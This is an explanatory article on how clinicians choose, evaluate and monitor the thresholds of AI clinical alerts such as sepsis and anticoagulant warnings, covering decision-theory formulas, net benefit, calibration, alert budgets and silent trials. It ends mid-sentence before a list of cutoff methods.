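# How clinicians set and audit the thresholds of AI clinical alerts

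## What an AI clinical alert is and what its threshold decides

An AI clinical alert is a warning sent to clinical staff based on the output of a statistical or machine-learning model. Hospitals use these alerts to flag patients who may be deteriorating and prescriptions that may do harm. The model turns data from the electronic health record into a numerical risk score, and software sends a warning when the score reaches a set level, the threshold. People choose the threshold, often at the hospital itself, and their choice largely determines how many warnings staff receive and how many serious cases trigger no warning.

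### A sepsis warning

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt fluids and antibiotics improve the odds of survival, but the early signs, such as a fast pulse or a fever, fit many other illnesses. Many hospitals therefore run software that checks every patient's record for signs of sepsis around the clock. One widely used model comes from Epic Systems, an American vendor of electronic health records. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to company figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

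*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs to version 2 of the model: age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medicines, procedures and earlier use of care. The model produces a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. In an invented example, a patient on a surgical ward has a score of 8 at ten in the evening, two nights after an operation. Then a nurse enters a faster pulse and a raised temperature, the laboratory returns a high white cell count, and the score rises to 31. The alert fires if the threshold is 25, but not yet if it is 35.

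What staff see next depends on how the hospital designed the alert. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes one design, used in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. The university's own model, COMPOSER, scores each patient hourly for the risk of sepsis in the next four hours. When a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose score is above the threshold, a message warns of severe sepsis and lists the main factors behind the score. The nurse picks one of three answers: no infection suspected, sepsis treatment or workup already in progress, or will notify the doctor immediately. After choosing the third, the nurse can open a secure chat with the doctor from inside the message to discuss the patient's care.

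This message appears only when the score is above the threshold and the nurse has the chart open. The software withholds the alert from patients on comfort care and those who have already had the standard package of sepsis treatment, and it marks a case as indeterminate when the data differ too much from the cases in the model's training set. Answering "no infection suspected" silences the alert for 8 hours, and either of the other two answers silences it for 12, so a nurse who wrongly rules out infection at 10 p.m. will get no second warning before 6 a.m. The San Diego team sent the alert to nurses because nurses open charts often, while an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once.

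The same university later added a large language model, a system trained on text, to the chain. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. The alert goes out at once if the score is above 0.75 and not at all if it is below 0.5. For scores in between, the language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, and a calculator ranks the possible diagnoses. The nurse then gets an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

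### A prescription warning

In the second example, a doctor orders an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. The right dose depends on the patient's age, weight and kidney function, and on the reason for treatment. Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026) built a system for South Korean teaching hospitals, described in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*.

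1. Once an hour, software collects the anticoagulant orders from the health record.
2. Each order goes through a set of fixed rules: 44 about the patient and 1,129 about drugs that interact.
3. Separately, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that the order will need a pharmacist's intervention. Its main training material was 75,200 orders from 2020, together with the record of which ones pharmacists had stepped in on.
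4. An order that breaks a rule gets the value 1. Every other order keeps the model's estimate.
5. The orders that either check has picked out appear on a dashboard, with the patient's details and the reason for the alert.
6. A pharmacist looks into the record and then contacts the prescriber, recommends a change, or writes down why the order can stand.

The prescriber hears only about orders that a pharmacist considers worth raising. The model also predicts what pharmacists would do rather than the chance that the patient will bleed. If pharmacists at the training hospital tended to overlook some kind of error, the model will tend to give that error a low score. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their training data may reflect one hospital's standard of intervention.

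Other systems send the warning straight to the prescriber. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied MedGuard, a product of the Taiwanese company AESOP Technology, in a hospital's outpatient clinics. Its developers mined 1.3 billion prescriptions to find which diagnoses and drugs tend to occur together. MedGuard flags a drug when nothing on the patient's chart explains it, such as azathioprine, which suppresses the immune system, for a patient with only diabetes and insomnia on record. The doctor can accept a suggested diagnosis, type in another or decline. A false alert here takes a doctor's time in the middle of a consultation, whereas in the Korean design it takes a pharmacist's time during a review that would happen anyway.

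### How AI alerts differ from rule-based ones

A rule-based alert fires when a patient meets a fixed condition that a person wrote. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* (2026) describes one that fires when a child meets at least three of five criteria, including a temperature below 36 or above 38.5 degrees Celsius and a breathing rate below 25 or above 50 a minute. The assigned nurse receives the alert and informs the doctor. Anyone can see why such an alert fired, but its cutoffs are rigid, so a temperature of 38.6 degrees meets the criterion and 38.4 does not, regardless of the child's other signs.

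A model combines many values, so several slightly abnormal ones can add up to a high score. However, the score may mean little by itself. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 from Epic's model does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Where it is poor, staff can learn what a score of 25 means only by counting the outcomes of patients who reached 25.

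Rule-based alerts usually have grades of severity instead of the threshold a model uses. *Evaluation of the effect of refined management of prospective prescription review rules* (2026) describes a Chinese county hospital that used four grades: an entry in the pharmacists' log, a pop-up reminder, a hold until the doctor gives a reason and a pharmacist reviews it, and an outright block. Both rule-based and model-based alerts can be interruptive, meaning the user must respond before continuing work, or passive, such as an icon on the screen. A hospital can also combine rules with a model, as the Korean hospital did. In its system, a broken rule always scores 1, the maximum, so changing the threshold would affect only the model's alerts.

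### One hospital in numbers

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 admissions, and in 200 of them the patient has the serious event the alert is meant to catch. The system sends 500 alerts, at most one per admission, and 120 of them are for patients who have the event.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious event | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| No serious event | 380 | 9,420 | 9,800 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

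These counts give most of the terms that clinicians need when they discuss a threshold:

- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the alert catches: 120 of 200, or 60%.
- A missed case is a real case without an alert. There are 80.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that point to a real case: 120 of 500, or 24%. Turned upside down, it gives the number needed to alert, about 4.2 alerts for each case caught.
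- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of admissions without an alert that were truly free of the event: 9,420 of 9,500, or 99.2%.
- Alert burden is the number of alerts that staff receive. If the 10,000 admissions fill a year, it is about 1.4 a day for the whole hospital.

The NPV is less impressive than it looks, because 98% of all admissions had no event, so a system that never sent an alert would have an NPV of 98%. The burden of 1.4 alerts a day is small when spread across twenty wards, but larger if one nurse receives them all. Real systems can also alert several times for the same patient, because they recalculate the score every hour or every 15 minutes, so counting patients can underestimate the burden.

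An override is a clinician's decision to dismiss an alert and continue care unchanged. If staff override 400 of the 500 alerts, 370 of them false and 30 correct, the override rate is 80%, but 370 of those decisions were right. Some of the other 30 may also be harmless, if the team had already begun treatment. The rest are events that the model detected but staff did not act on, and for the patient they differ little from the 80 events that the model missed.

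Alert fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from too many alerts or too many useless ones, is hard to measure. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have mostly inferred it from overrides and response times, although it is a state of mind. It also notes that they disagree on whether fatigue comes from mental overload or from growing used to the same message. Overrides are a weak measure of fatigue because even fully attentive staff would dismiss most of the 380 false alerts in the invented hospital.

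### What a higher or a lower threshold does

With a higher threshold, the system sends fewer than 500 alerts. Most of the alerts removed will be false, so the number of false alerts falls below 380. Some of the 120 correct alerts will usually disappear too, and each becomes a missed case, adding to the existing 80 and lowering sensitivity. PPV normally rises because the patients still above the threshold have the highest scores, though it may not if the model is poor.

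Lowering the threshold does the reverse. The system catches more of the 200 events and misses fewer than 80, but false alerts rise above 380. They usually rise much faster than correct alerts because 9,800 admissions had no event. With a threshold of zero, the system would send an alert for all 10,000 admissions, miss no events and have a PPV of 2%. Moving the threshold reduces either missed events or false alerts but increases the other, and reducing both takes a better model or better data.

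Changing the threshold adds or removes alerts only for patients whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds, so it helps to look at those patients when considering a change. When a hospital lowers the threshold, each extra case it detects will normally require more alerts than the average of 4.2.

How many false alerts a hospital can accept depends on what follows an alert. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, give the example of a model that predicts death and an alert that recommends a palliative care consultation. If specialists are scarce and every alert leads to a consultation, the team will want few false alerts and therefore a high threshold. If the patient's own doctors first check whether a consultation makes sense, the team can use a lower threshold, but those doctors take on the extra work.

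### Who chooses, and who checks afterwards

The vendor often recommends a starting threshold. Epic recommended a score of 25 for the first evaluation of version 2 of its sepsis model, and each health system then picks its own threshold from local test results (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). For version 1, the recommended score was 6. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes two emergency departments in Houston that used this threshold, with an interruptive alert to both doctors and nurses. Both versions use a scale from 0 to 100, but a threshold that suits one version is a poor guide to the right threshold for the next.

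It is also unsafe to reuse one hospital's threshold at another. At Mass General Brigham, the Boston health system where Dutta and colleagues work, Epic supplied the model's design and list of inputs, and local staff matched those inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 of their own patient encounters. After such training, a patient who scores 25 in Boston can be quite different from one who scores 25 elsewhere. The model's accuracy also varies between hospitals.

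Several groups within a hospital help set the threshold. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, Yan and colleagues require every project to have a clinical champion and a steering group drawn from several professions. The champion is a clinician who gives the project time and prepares colleagues for the predictions. Data scientists build the model and show the clinical team the number of alerts, the PPV and the sensitivity at several thresholds, and the clinical team chooses one. Clinical informatics staff, who fit software to the way wards and clinics work, plan where the alert appears and what staff should do in response.

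Pharmacists do much of this work for medication alerts. *Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders* (2025) describes a hospital where a working group of pharmacists writes and maintains the rules, and a reviewing pharmacist separates true alerts from false ones before an order goes to the nurses. Pharmacists there can also apply to add a missing rule or change one that a department finds unsuitable. Nurses are often the first to see a sepsis alert, and doctors decide on treatment. Ostermayer and colleagues suggest that hospitals evaluate separate thresholds for nurses and doctors. Hospital committees may have to approve the resulting thresholds, depending on local policy and law.

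Setting the threshold is the first of three jobs. The second is auditing, which means searching for the 80 missed cases. These patients never had an alert, so they aren't in the alert log, and somebody has to look for them among the 9,500 admissions without one. Jeong and colleagues had at least two pharmacists review every anticoagulant order from chosen days, including those without an alert. This method is thorough, but it is so laborious that each check covered only one to five days.

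The third job is monitoring how many alerts arrive, who dismisses them and why, and whether the model still performs as it did when the team chose the threshold. Before launch, a hospital can estimate how many alerts the model will send by running a silent trial, in which the model scores live patients but staff do not see the alerts. A silent trial cannot show how nurses will respond to repeated false alarms. If the hospital later finds that nurses dismiss the alerts without reading them, it can raise the threshold, send the alerts to someone else or replace the pop-up with a passive display.

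## What decision theory says about where to set a threshold

Decision theory studies how to choose between actions whose results are uncertain. It gives a formula for setting an alert's threshold from the benefit of alerting on a real case and the harm of a false alert. The formula takes a few lines to derive, but it is harder to estimate the benefit and harm, or to adapt the threshold to a ward with too few staff to answer every alert.

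### The basic rule

Suppose a patient's risk of the serious event is p. The software either sends an alert or stays silent, and the patient either is a real case or is not, so there are four possible outcomes. In an invented example, a clinical team rates each outcome from 0 (worst) to 100 (best):

| | Real case | Not a real case |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 60 | 99 |
| No alert | 41 | 100 |

The benefit of alerting on a real case, B, is 60 − 41 = 19. The cost of a false alert, C, is 100 − 99 = 1. The rule then follows:

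1. With probability p the patient is a real case and the alert gains B, so the expected gain is p × B.
2. With probability 1 − p the patient is not a real case and the alert costs C, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C.
3. The alert is worth sending when p × B > (1 − p) × C.
4. Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C.
5. Dividing by B + C gives p > C/(B + C).

With B equal to 19 times C, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If 100 patients each have exactly that risk, alerting on all of them gains 19 points for each of the 5 expected cases and loses 1 point for each of the other 95 patients, so the gain and loss balance at 95 points each.

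The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. If catching one real case justifies up to 99 false alerts, the threshold is 1%, and if it justifies up to 9, the threshold is 10%. If a missed case and a false alert are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A team that picks the threshold with the fewest total errors is therefore treating a missed case of sepsis and a false alert as equally serious, probably without meaning to.

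*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) traces the first formal medical versions of the rule to papers on treatment decisions that Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published in 1975 and 1980. The later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derives two thresholds for a doctor who can also order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and in between test first and act on the result. The San Diego sepsis system has the same two-threshold structure, with a language model's search of the notes in place of the test.

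An alert usually asks someone to check a patient, which is less of a burden than treating them, so the threshold for an alert can be lower than the threshold for treatment. B also depends on what would happen without the alert. If the team has already started antibiotics, an alert about sepsis adds almost no benefit, however high the risk. Because the software keeps updating the score, it can still alert later if it doesn't alert now, so B is strictly the gain from alerting now instead of at the next scoring.

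The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes a serious side effect, assumed to be as bad as a heart attack, in 1% of patients. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, its benefit and harm balance for a patient whose risk is 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, they balance at 5%.

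A team should set the threshold by the risk of the patients just above it, and the average risk across all alerts should be higher. In the invented hospital, the PPV of all alerts together was 24%. A team there that accepts 19 false alerts per real case should lower the threshold until the patients just above it have a 5% risk. The overall PPV will normally still be well above 5%, and the team should not try to bring it down to that level.

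### Net benefit and decision curves

The same ratio can be used to judge a whole alert system. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, start from the assumption that the risk at which a patient would opt for treatment reveals how that patient weighs a false positive against a false negative. From this they derive the net benefit of a model. If N is the number of patients and t is the threshold probability, then:

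Net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The last factor, t ÷ (1 − t), equals C/B and converts false alerts into an equivalent number of real cases. At a threshold of 5% it is 1/19, so 19 false alerts cancel out one real case.

The invented hospital had 120 correct alerts and 380 false ones. At a threshold of 5%, the false alerts cancel out 380/19 = 20 real cases, which leaves 100. The system is then worth as much as one that found 100 cases per 10,000 admissions with no false alerts at all, a net benefit of 0.01. Other values of t give other results for the same 500 alerts:

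| Threshold probability | False alerts accepted per real case | Net benefit of the 500 alerts, in cases per 10,000 | Net benefit of alerting for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 118 | 151 |
| 5% | 19 | 100 | −316 |
| 20% | 4 | 25 | −2,250 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −43 | −4,000 |

Sending no alerts has a net benefit of zero. This system also has a net benefit of zero at a threshold probability of 24%, which is its PPV. Checking every patient is better than using the system if the team would accept 199 false alerts per case, but the hospital would do better to switch it off if the team would accept only two.

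The table uses the same 500 alerts for every value of t, as if the system's output were only yes or no. When a model gives probabilities, analysts recount the true and false positives at each value of t. They then plot net benefit against t to get the decision curve, and add lines for intervening on everyone and on no one for comparison.

Vickers and colleagues illustrate the curve with a hypothetical study of men who have a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer, 10% of whom have a high-grade tumour. Biopsy is painful and can cause sepsis, but they consider it unreasonable to require a risk of high-grade cancer above 20% before accepting a biopsy, so they stop the curve there. The prediction model has the highest net benefit except at thresholds below 2 or 3%, where biopsying every man is better. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 biopsies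 per 100 men without missing a high-grade cancer.

Researchers sometimes make the mistake of using a decision curve to choose a threshold. They find that a model does best at thresholds between 30 and 40%, say, and recommend treating patients above that range. Vickers and colleagues call this a fundamental misunderstanding. Researchers should first choose a reasonable range of thresholds based on the harms of the two errors, then use the curve to check whether the model beats the alternatives across that range.

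### Why the score has to be a calibrated probability

The rule compares the model's score with C/(B + C), which is meaningful only if the score is a true probability. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction from a model by 10. This would not change the ranking of patients or the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. But a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4%, and would probably decline a biopsy. They also cite a real comparison in which a prostate model had a lower net benefit than biopsying every man with a raised blood test, because the model underestimated the risk of cancer.

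A hospital can use the rule with an uncalibrated score, such as the Epic sepsis model's, if it first uses past patients' outcomes to convert scores into risks. If the rule gives a threshold of 5% risk, the right threshold is the score at which about 1 in 20 past patients went on to have the event. The count should include only patients at or near that score, because including everyone above it would overstate the risk at the threshold.

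Translation works less well when the model is wrong in more complicated ways, for example when it overestimates risk in one kind of patient and underestimates it in another. Dominitz and Manski calculated the largest loss that a decision-maker could suffer from treating a model's predictions as accurate. That loss is zero with a correct model, the right thresholds and unlimited data, but it is usually above zero with an incorrect model, and the threshold that suits a correct model may then be a poor one. In their computations, which used one patient characteristic with four possible values, the loss was often close to zero when the threshold suited the model and risk was known never to fall as the characteristic increased. These results give little indication of how large the problem is in a hospital model with dozens of inputs.

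The threshold also depends on whether the model predicts a disease or the harm that the disease causes. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn against counting the same harm twice. The classic rule keeps the probability of disease separate from the harm the disease causes, but many models predict the harm itself, such as a new blood clot. For these models, the threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events that treatment prevents. If a drug has a 1% harm and prevents a fifth of events, the threshold is 5%, as in the heart attack example. If a model instead predicts an underlying disease that leads to the event in only half of untreated patients, the threshold doubles to 10%. A team that borrows a threshold from a guideline therefore needs to check that it applies to what the team's own model predicts.

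### Why B and C are value judgments

A model can estimate p from patients' records, but the records don't show how many needless interruptions are worth accepting to catch one case of sepsis. Research can supply part of the answer, such as how many deaths early antibiotics prevent or how many minutes a false alert takes, but someone still has to weigh the deaths against the minutes. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the acceptable ratio of needless interruptions to cases caught as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients.

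The number of false positives people will accept for one more true positive varies widely. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* reports an experiment on screening for bowel cancer by CT scan. On average, participants thought it worth accepting 2,250 extra false positives to find one more cancer, but only 6 to find one more polyp. By the formula, these answers give thresholds of about 0.04% for cancer and 14% for polyps on the same scan. Dominitz and Manski mention an American guideline that recommends considering a preventive drug when a woman's five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%. This threshold implies that it is acceptable to treat about 59 women unnecessarily in order to treat one correctly.

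Every threshold implies some ratio, even if nobody has discussed it. Suppose a hospital keeps the vendor's recommended threshold of 25, and 1 in 10 of its patients with that score turn out to have sepsis. The hospital is then acting as if catching one real case were worth 9 false alerts. Staff can't know whether they agree with that ratio until somebody works it out.

Developers sometimes set the ratio themselves. Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained models on American survey data to detect misuse of prescription opioids, and weighted a missed case three times as heavily as a false alarm. By the basic rule, this implies a threshold of 25% on a calibrated probability. The 3 was one of four values they tried in a computer search for good settings. For one of the models, they chose the cutoff with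 the highest F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV but does not include the 3-to-1 ratio. Their evaluation lets clinicians apply different weights, but only after the developers have chosen the training ratio and the cutoff.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing models on new data, recommends choosing the threshold with clinical experts and patient focus groups before analysing clinical usefulness. It suggests a range, because one threshold is unlikely to suit every setting and person. A practical way to start such a discussion is to ask general practitioners the question described in *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, which is how many urgent referrals of patients without cancer they would accept for each cancer found. An answer of 19 gives a threshold of 5% (1 in 20).

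### When staff are limited and do not always respond

The basic rule considers each patient separately. It assumes that someone acts on every alert and that acting on an alert takes nothing from other patients. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, people request a service that has a fixed number of places, and an alert makes a request more likely. If requests exceed places, the service picks at random among those who asked.

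Their example has 100 people. Each has a 10% chance of requesting the service unprompted and a 60% chance if flagged. The true chances of needing the service are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the algorithm ranks people perfectly. Flagging the top 40% produces 24 requests from flagged people and 6 from the other 60, for a total of 30. If the service has 40 places, 10 stay empty, and the best share to flag is the top 60%, which produces 40 requests. If the service has only 10 places, the best share falls to 30%.

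From these assumptions one can work out how many people who truly need the service will get it:

| Share flagged | Requests | Average chance that a requester needs the service | Needs met with 10 places | Needs met with 40 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 20 | 70% | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 25 | 71% | 7.1 | 17.8 |
| 40% | 30 | 70% | 7.0 | 21.0 |
| 60% | 40 | 65% | 6.5 | 26.0 |
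| 100% | 60 | 50% | 5.0 | 20.0 |

Flagging 30 people and attracting 25 requests for only 10 places can make sense because some people ask without an alert, and most of them have a low chance of needing the service. Flagging people at high risk raises their share among the requests, so more of the places go to them. But flagging too many brings in people at lower risk, who then take places from those at highest risk.

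Chan and colleagues prove that the best threshold is whichever is lower, the one that maximizes the average value of a request or the one that brings in just enough requests to fill the places. With 10 places, a manager who only matched requests to places would flag nobody, because 10 people ask without being flagged, and would meet 5.0 needs instead of 7.1.

The table also shows that some threshold errors matter more than others. With 40 places, flagging 60% instead of 40% meets five more needs. With 10 places, flagging 30% instead of 40% meets only 0.1 more. In this example, a service short of places loses little from a moderately wrong threshold, but much more from flagging no one or everyone.

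The team then applied the model to sepsis alerts, using records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. The hospitals used rule-based alerts and were considering a switch to Epic's score. In the simulation, one physician assistant covers 200 patients during an eight-hour shift and can check between 10 and 100 of them. The chance of a check is 10% without an alert and 60% with one. Success means that a patient who develops sepsis within eight hours is checked during the shift.

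Chan and colleagues compared their best threshold with two fixed thresholds that flagged the top 20% and top 40% of patients. The fixed thresholds lost up to 40% of the attainable benefit. When checks were scarce, the hospital would need about 67% more staff capacity to make up that loss. A fixed threshold did well only when it happened to match the staffing level. It flagged too many patients when checks were scarce and too few when they were plentiful.

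The simulation also compared Epic's model, with an AUC of 0.826, with one the team trained, with an AUC of 0.806, each at its own best threshold. When the physician assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the team's model found 13.1% more sepsis cases on average, and up to 22.8% more, despite its lower AUC. AUC averages performance over all possible thresholds, including many that the hospital would never use. A hospital choosing between two products should therefore compare their sensitivity at the number of alerts it can handle.

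These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. The figures of 10% and 60% are a clinical collaborator's estimates, not measurements. The two fixed thresholds would put 40 or 80 of the 200 patients on the list each shift, so a hospital that already alerts more sparingly may have less to gain when staff are scarce. The simulated physician assistant also picks at random among the patients awaiting a check, whereas a real one might start with the sickest. When Chan and colleagues had the simulated staff always take the highest scores first, extra alerts did less harm and the best threshold could be lower, but the two fixed thresholds still lost up to 50% when few checks were available.

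In this model, a false alert does harm only by taking a place from someone else. C is therefore small on a quiet shift and large on a busy one, and a single threshold for all shifts is a compromise. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, build the same idea into net benefit by calculating how much of it remains when, for example, only three intensive care beds are free. If the hospital can convert surgical beds for very high-risk patients, it recovers some of the lost net benefit, but each false positive in a converted bed carries a heavier penalty.

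### Starting from an alert budget

Some teams find it easier to say how many alerts they can handle than to put a value on a missed case. Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, propose that the clinical team agree on an alert budget before developers train the model. They illustrate it with a 20-bed intensive care unit:

1. The software scores each patient six times a day, which makes 120 scorings.
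2. If 5% of scorings trigger an alert, the unit gets 6 alerts a day, or about 2,190 a year.
3. With a PPV of 20%, about 5 of the 6 need no action.
4. The unit decides that it will accept at most 2 alerts a day, and that at least one in three must be actionable.
5. The alert rate can then be no higher than 2/120, or 1.7%, and the PPV no lower than 0.33.

Martin-Loeches and Cai stress that these numbers are examples, and that the right budget depends on staffing, how urgent the event is, whether the alert interrupts work, and what happens to a patient whose deterioration goes unnoticed.

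A budget still involves a value judgment because it implies a ratio of B to C. At 6 alerts a day and a PPV of 20%, the unit gets 1.2 correct alerts a day. If a budget caps alerts at 2 a day and the PPV rises to one third, it gets 0.67. The cap removes about 3.5 false alerts and 0.5 correct ones a day, or 6.5 false alerts for each correct one. A team content with this exchange values a correct alert at no more than 6.5 false ones. If the team had said a real case was worth 19 false alerts, its budget would be too tight. Doing both calculations shows the team whether its budget is consistent with the ratio it stated.

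The budget must also specify which alerts it counts. Zhao (2026), in *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden*, tested alerts for low blood pressure during surgery on recordings from one hospital. For each type of alert, Zhao picked the threshold that caught the most episodes within a fixed budget, such as one false alert per four hours, and then applied it unchanged to other patients. The budget counted only alerts that matched no episode. It excluded repeat alerts and alerts during an episode already under way, so staff would receive more alerts than the budgeted number. A threshold that stays within budget on old records may also produce a different number of alerts on new patients, who may be sicker or measured more often.

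### Objections to the theory

The theory's weakest assumption is that people respond to every alert at the same rate. Chan and colleagues keep the chance of a response at 60% whether staff receive few alerts or many. But *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) notes that frequent, low-quality alerts can cause fatigue and more overrides. In the example with 40 places, raising the share flagged from 40% to 60% increased the needs met from 21 to 26. If the extra alerts lowered the response rate from 60% to below about 48%, the service would meet fewer than 21 needs, because flagged people at the highest risk would respond less often too.

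This changes the meaning of C. A false alert takes a minute of a nurse's time, and it may also make the nurse slower to answer a correct alert for another patient the next day. The second effect is hard to measure and easy to leave out, but omitting it makes the calculated threshold too low. A hospital could estimate it by recording how the response rate changes as the number of alerts rises, and then repeat the calculation with the measured rates.

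Clinicians also disagree about the inputs. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 22 of 65 radiologists agreed that the time spent on false alerts outweighed the benefits of a tool for detecting bleeding in the skull. Some of this disagreement may reflect different experiences with the tool rather than different values, but a single threshold would still leave part of the group dissatisfied. *Utility of pre-operative haemoglobin concentration to guide peri-operative blood tests*, which is about hip and knee replacements, treats thresholds from 0.1% to 1% as plausible for deciding who needs blood tests. A team that chooses 0.1% accepts 999 unnecessary sets of tests for each patient who needs a transfusion, while a team that chooses 1% accepts 99. When the reasonable range is this wide, the formula can rule out extreme thresholds,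 but the team still has to choose one within the range.

Patients may weigh the errors differently from staff. The patient suffers most from a missed case, while much of the burden of a false alert falls on nurses and doctors, so a threshold chosen by staff alone could be too high from the patient's point of view. False alerts can also hurt patients, through unnecessary antibiotics or attention drawn away from someone sicker. The bowel screening experiment found that patients and professionals both valued finding more disease above avoiding false positives, but its averages combine the two groups, so they can't be used to measure the difference between them. Djulbegovic and colleagues include the decision-maker's values in the formula by multiplying the harm of treatment. A patient who dreads that harm twice as much as the disease has double the threshold. A doctor and a patient can work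 this out when they discuss a drug, but an alert for a whole ward fires before anyone has asked the patient, so the hospital has to choose a value on behalf of everyone there.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also report that doctors have made little use of the threshold model, partly because its results looked implausibly far from the thresholds doctors use in practice. They suggest that some of the gap comes from applying the wrong version of the formula, and that people often depart from expected utility theory, on which it rests, for instance to avoid regret. If experienced staff prefer a different threshold from the calculated one, they may therefore be inconsistent, or they may know of a downside that the team left out of B and C. The team can find out which by showing them how many alerts and missed cases each threshold would produce on their ward.

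## Tests on past records and silent trials: the figures clinicians choose from

A hospital can estimate how many alerts and missed cases each threshold would produce before staff receive any alerts. Data scientists run the model on the records of past patients, whose outcomes are known, and count what would have happened at each threshold. They can then run it on current patients in a silent trial, with the alerts hidden from staff. Both methods cost far less than a clinical trial, but published tests often leave out the figures that a ward needs. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection*, a review of models for intensive care, found that studies reported AUC most often and were inconsistent in reporting PPV, false alert rates and sensitivity at a set threshold.

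### How a hospital in Toronto presents the choice

At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, the clinical team chooses a threshold from a short table. Yan and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 930 records from ten months, of which 205 are real cases:

| How the threshold was picked | Threshold | Alerts | Cases caught | Cases missed | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
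| Aim for 2 alerts per real case | 0.586 | 72 | 39 | 166 | 19% | 54% |
| Youden's index | 0.192 | 494 | 154 | 51 | 75% | 31% |
| Aim for 3 alerts per real case | 0.182 | 520 | 162 | 43 | 79% | 31% |

The data scientists pick each threshold on one set of records and count the alerts on another, because a threshold tends to look better on the records used to pick it. The alert rate on the second set can differ slightly from the target. Here, the threshold meant to give 3 alerts per real case gave 3.2, and the one meant to give 2 gave 1.8.

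Lowering the threshold from 0.586 to 0.192 adds 422 alerts. Of these, 115 catch a real case and 307 are false, which is about 2.7 false alerts per catch. The 72 alerts already sent at 0.586 included less than one false alert per catch. A team that accepts 19 false alerts per real case, like the one in the earlier example, should still clearly prefer 0.192 to 0.586, and should ask to see lower thresholds too. The last step, from 494 alerts to 520, catches 8 more cases and adds 18 false alerts. That rate is slightly better than in the previous step, but with only 26 alerts the difference could easily be chance.

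The right row also depends on what staff will do after an alert, as in the earlier example of palliative care consultations. If every alert leads to a consultation, the strict threshold, with 72 alerts in ten months, would mean about 7 consultations a month, and the model would miss four in five of the patients who die. If the patients' own doctors check each alert first, the team might choose the row with 494 alerts, or about 49 a month. About 15 of those 49 patients are real cases, so even if the doctors filtered out every false alert, the specialists could still receive about twice as many referrals as with the strict threshold. Yan and colleagues add that a team unable to respond to 49 alerts a month may be better off with another threshold.

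Once the team has chosen a threshold, the model goes into a silent trial at that setting. The team approves the launch only when it is satisfied with the results.

### Formulas that pick a cutoff

Many studies use a statistical formula to choose the threshold, or cutoff. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, compared several on the records of 48,790 admissions to Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea. The model, VC-MAES, gives ward patients a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of a major adverse event in the next six hours. The study counted cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care. Four of the methods were:

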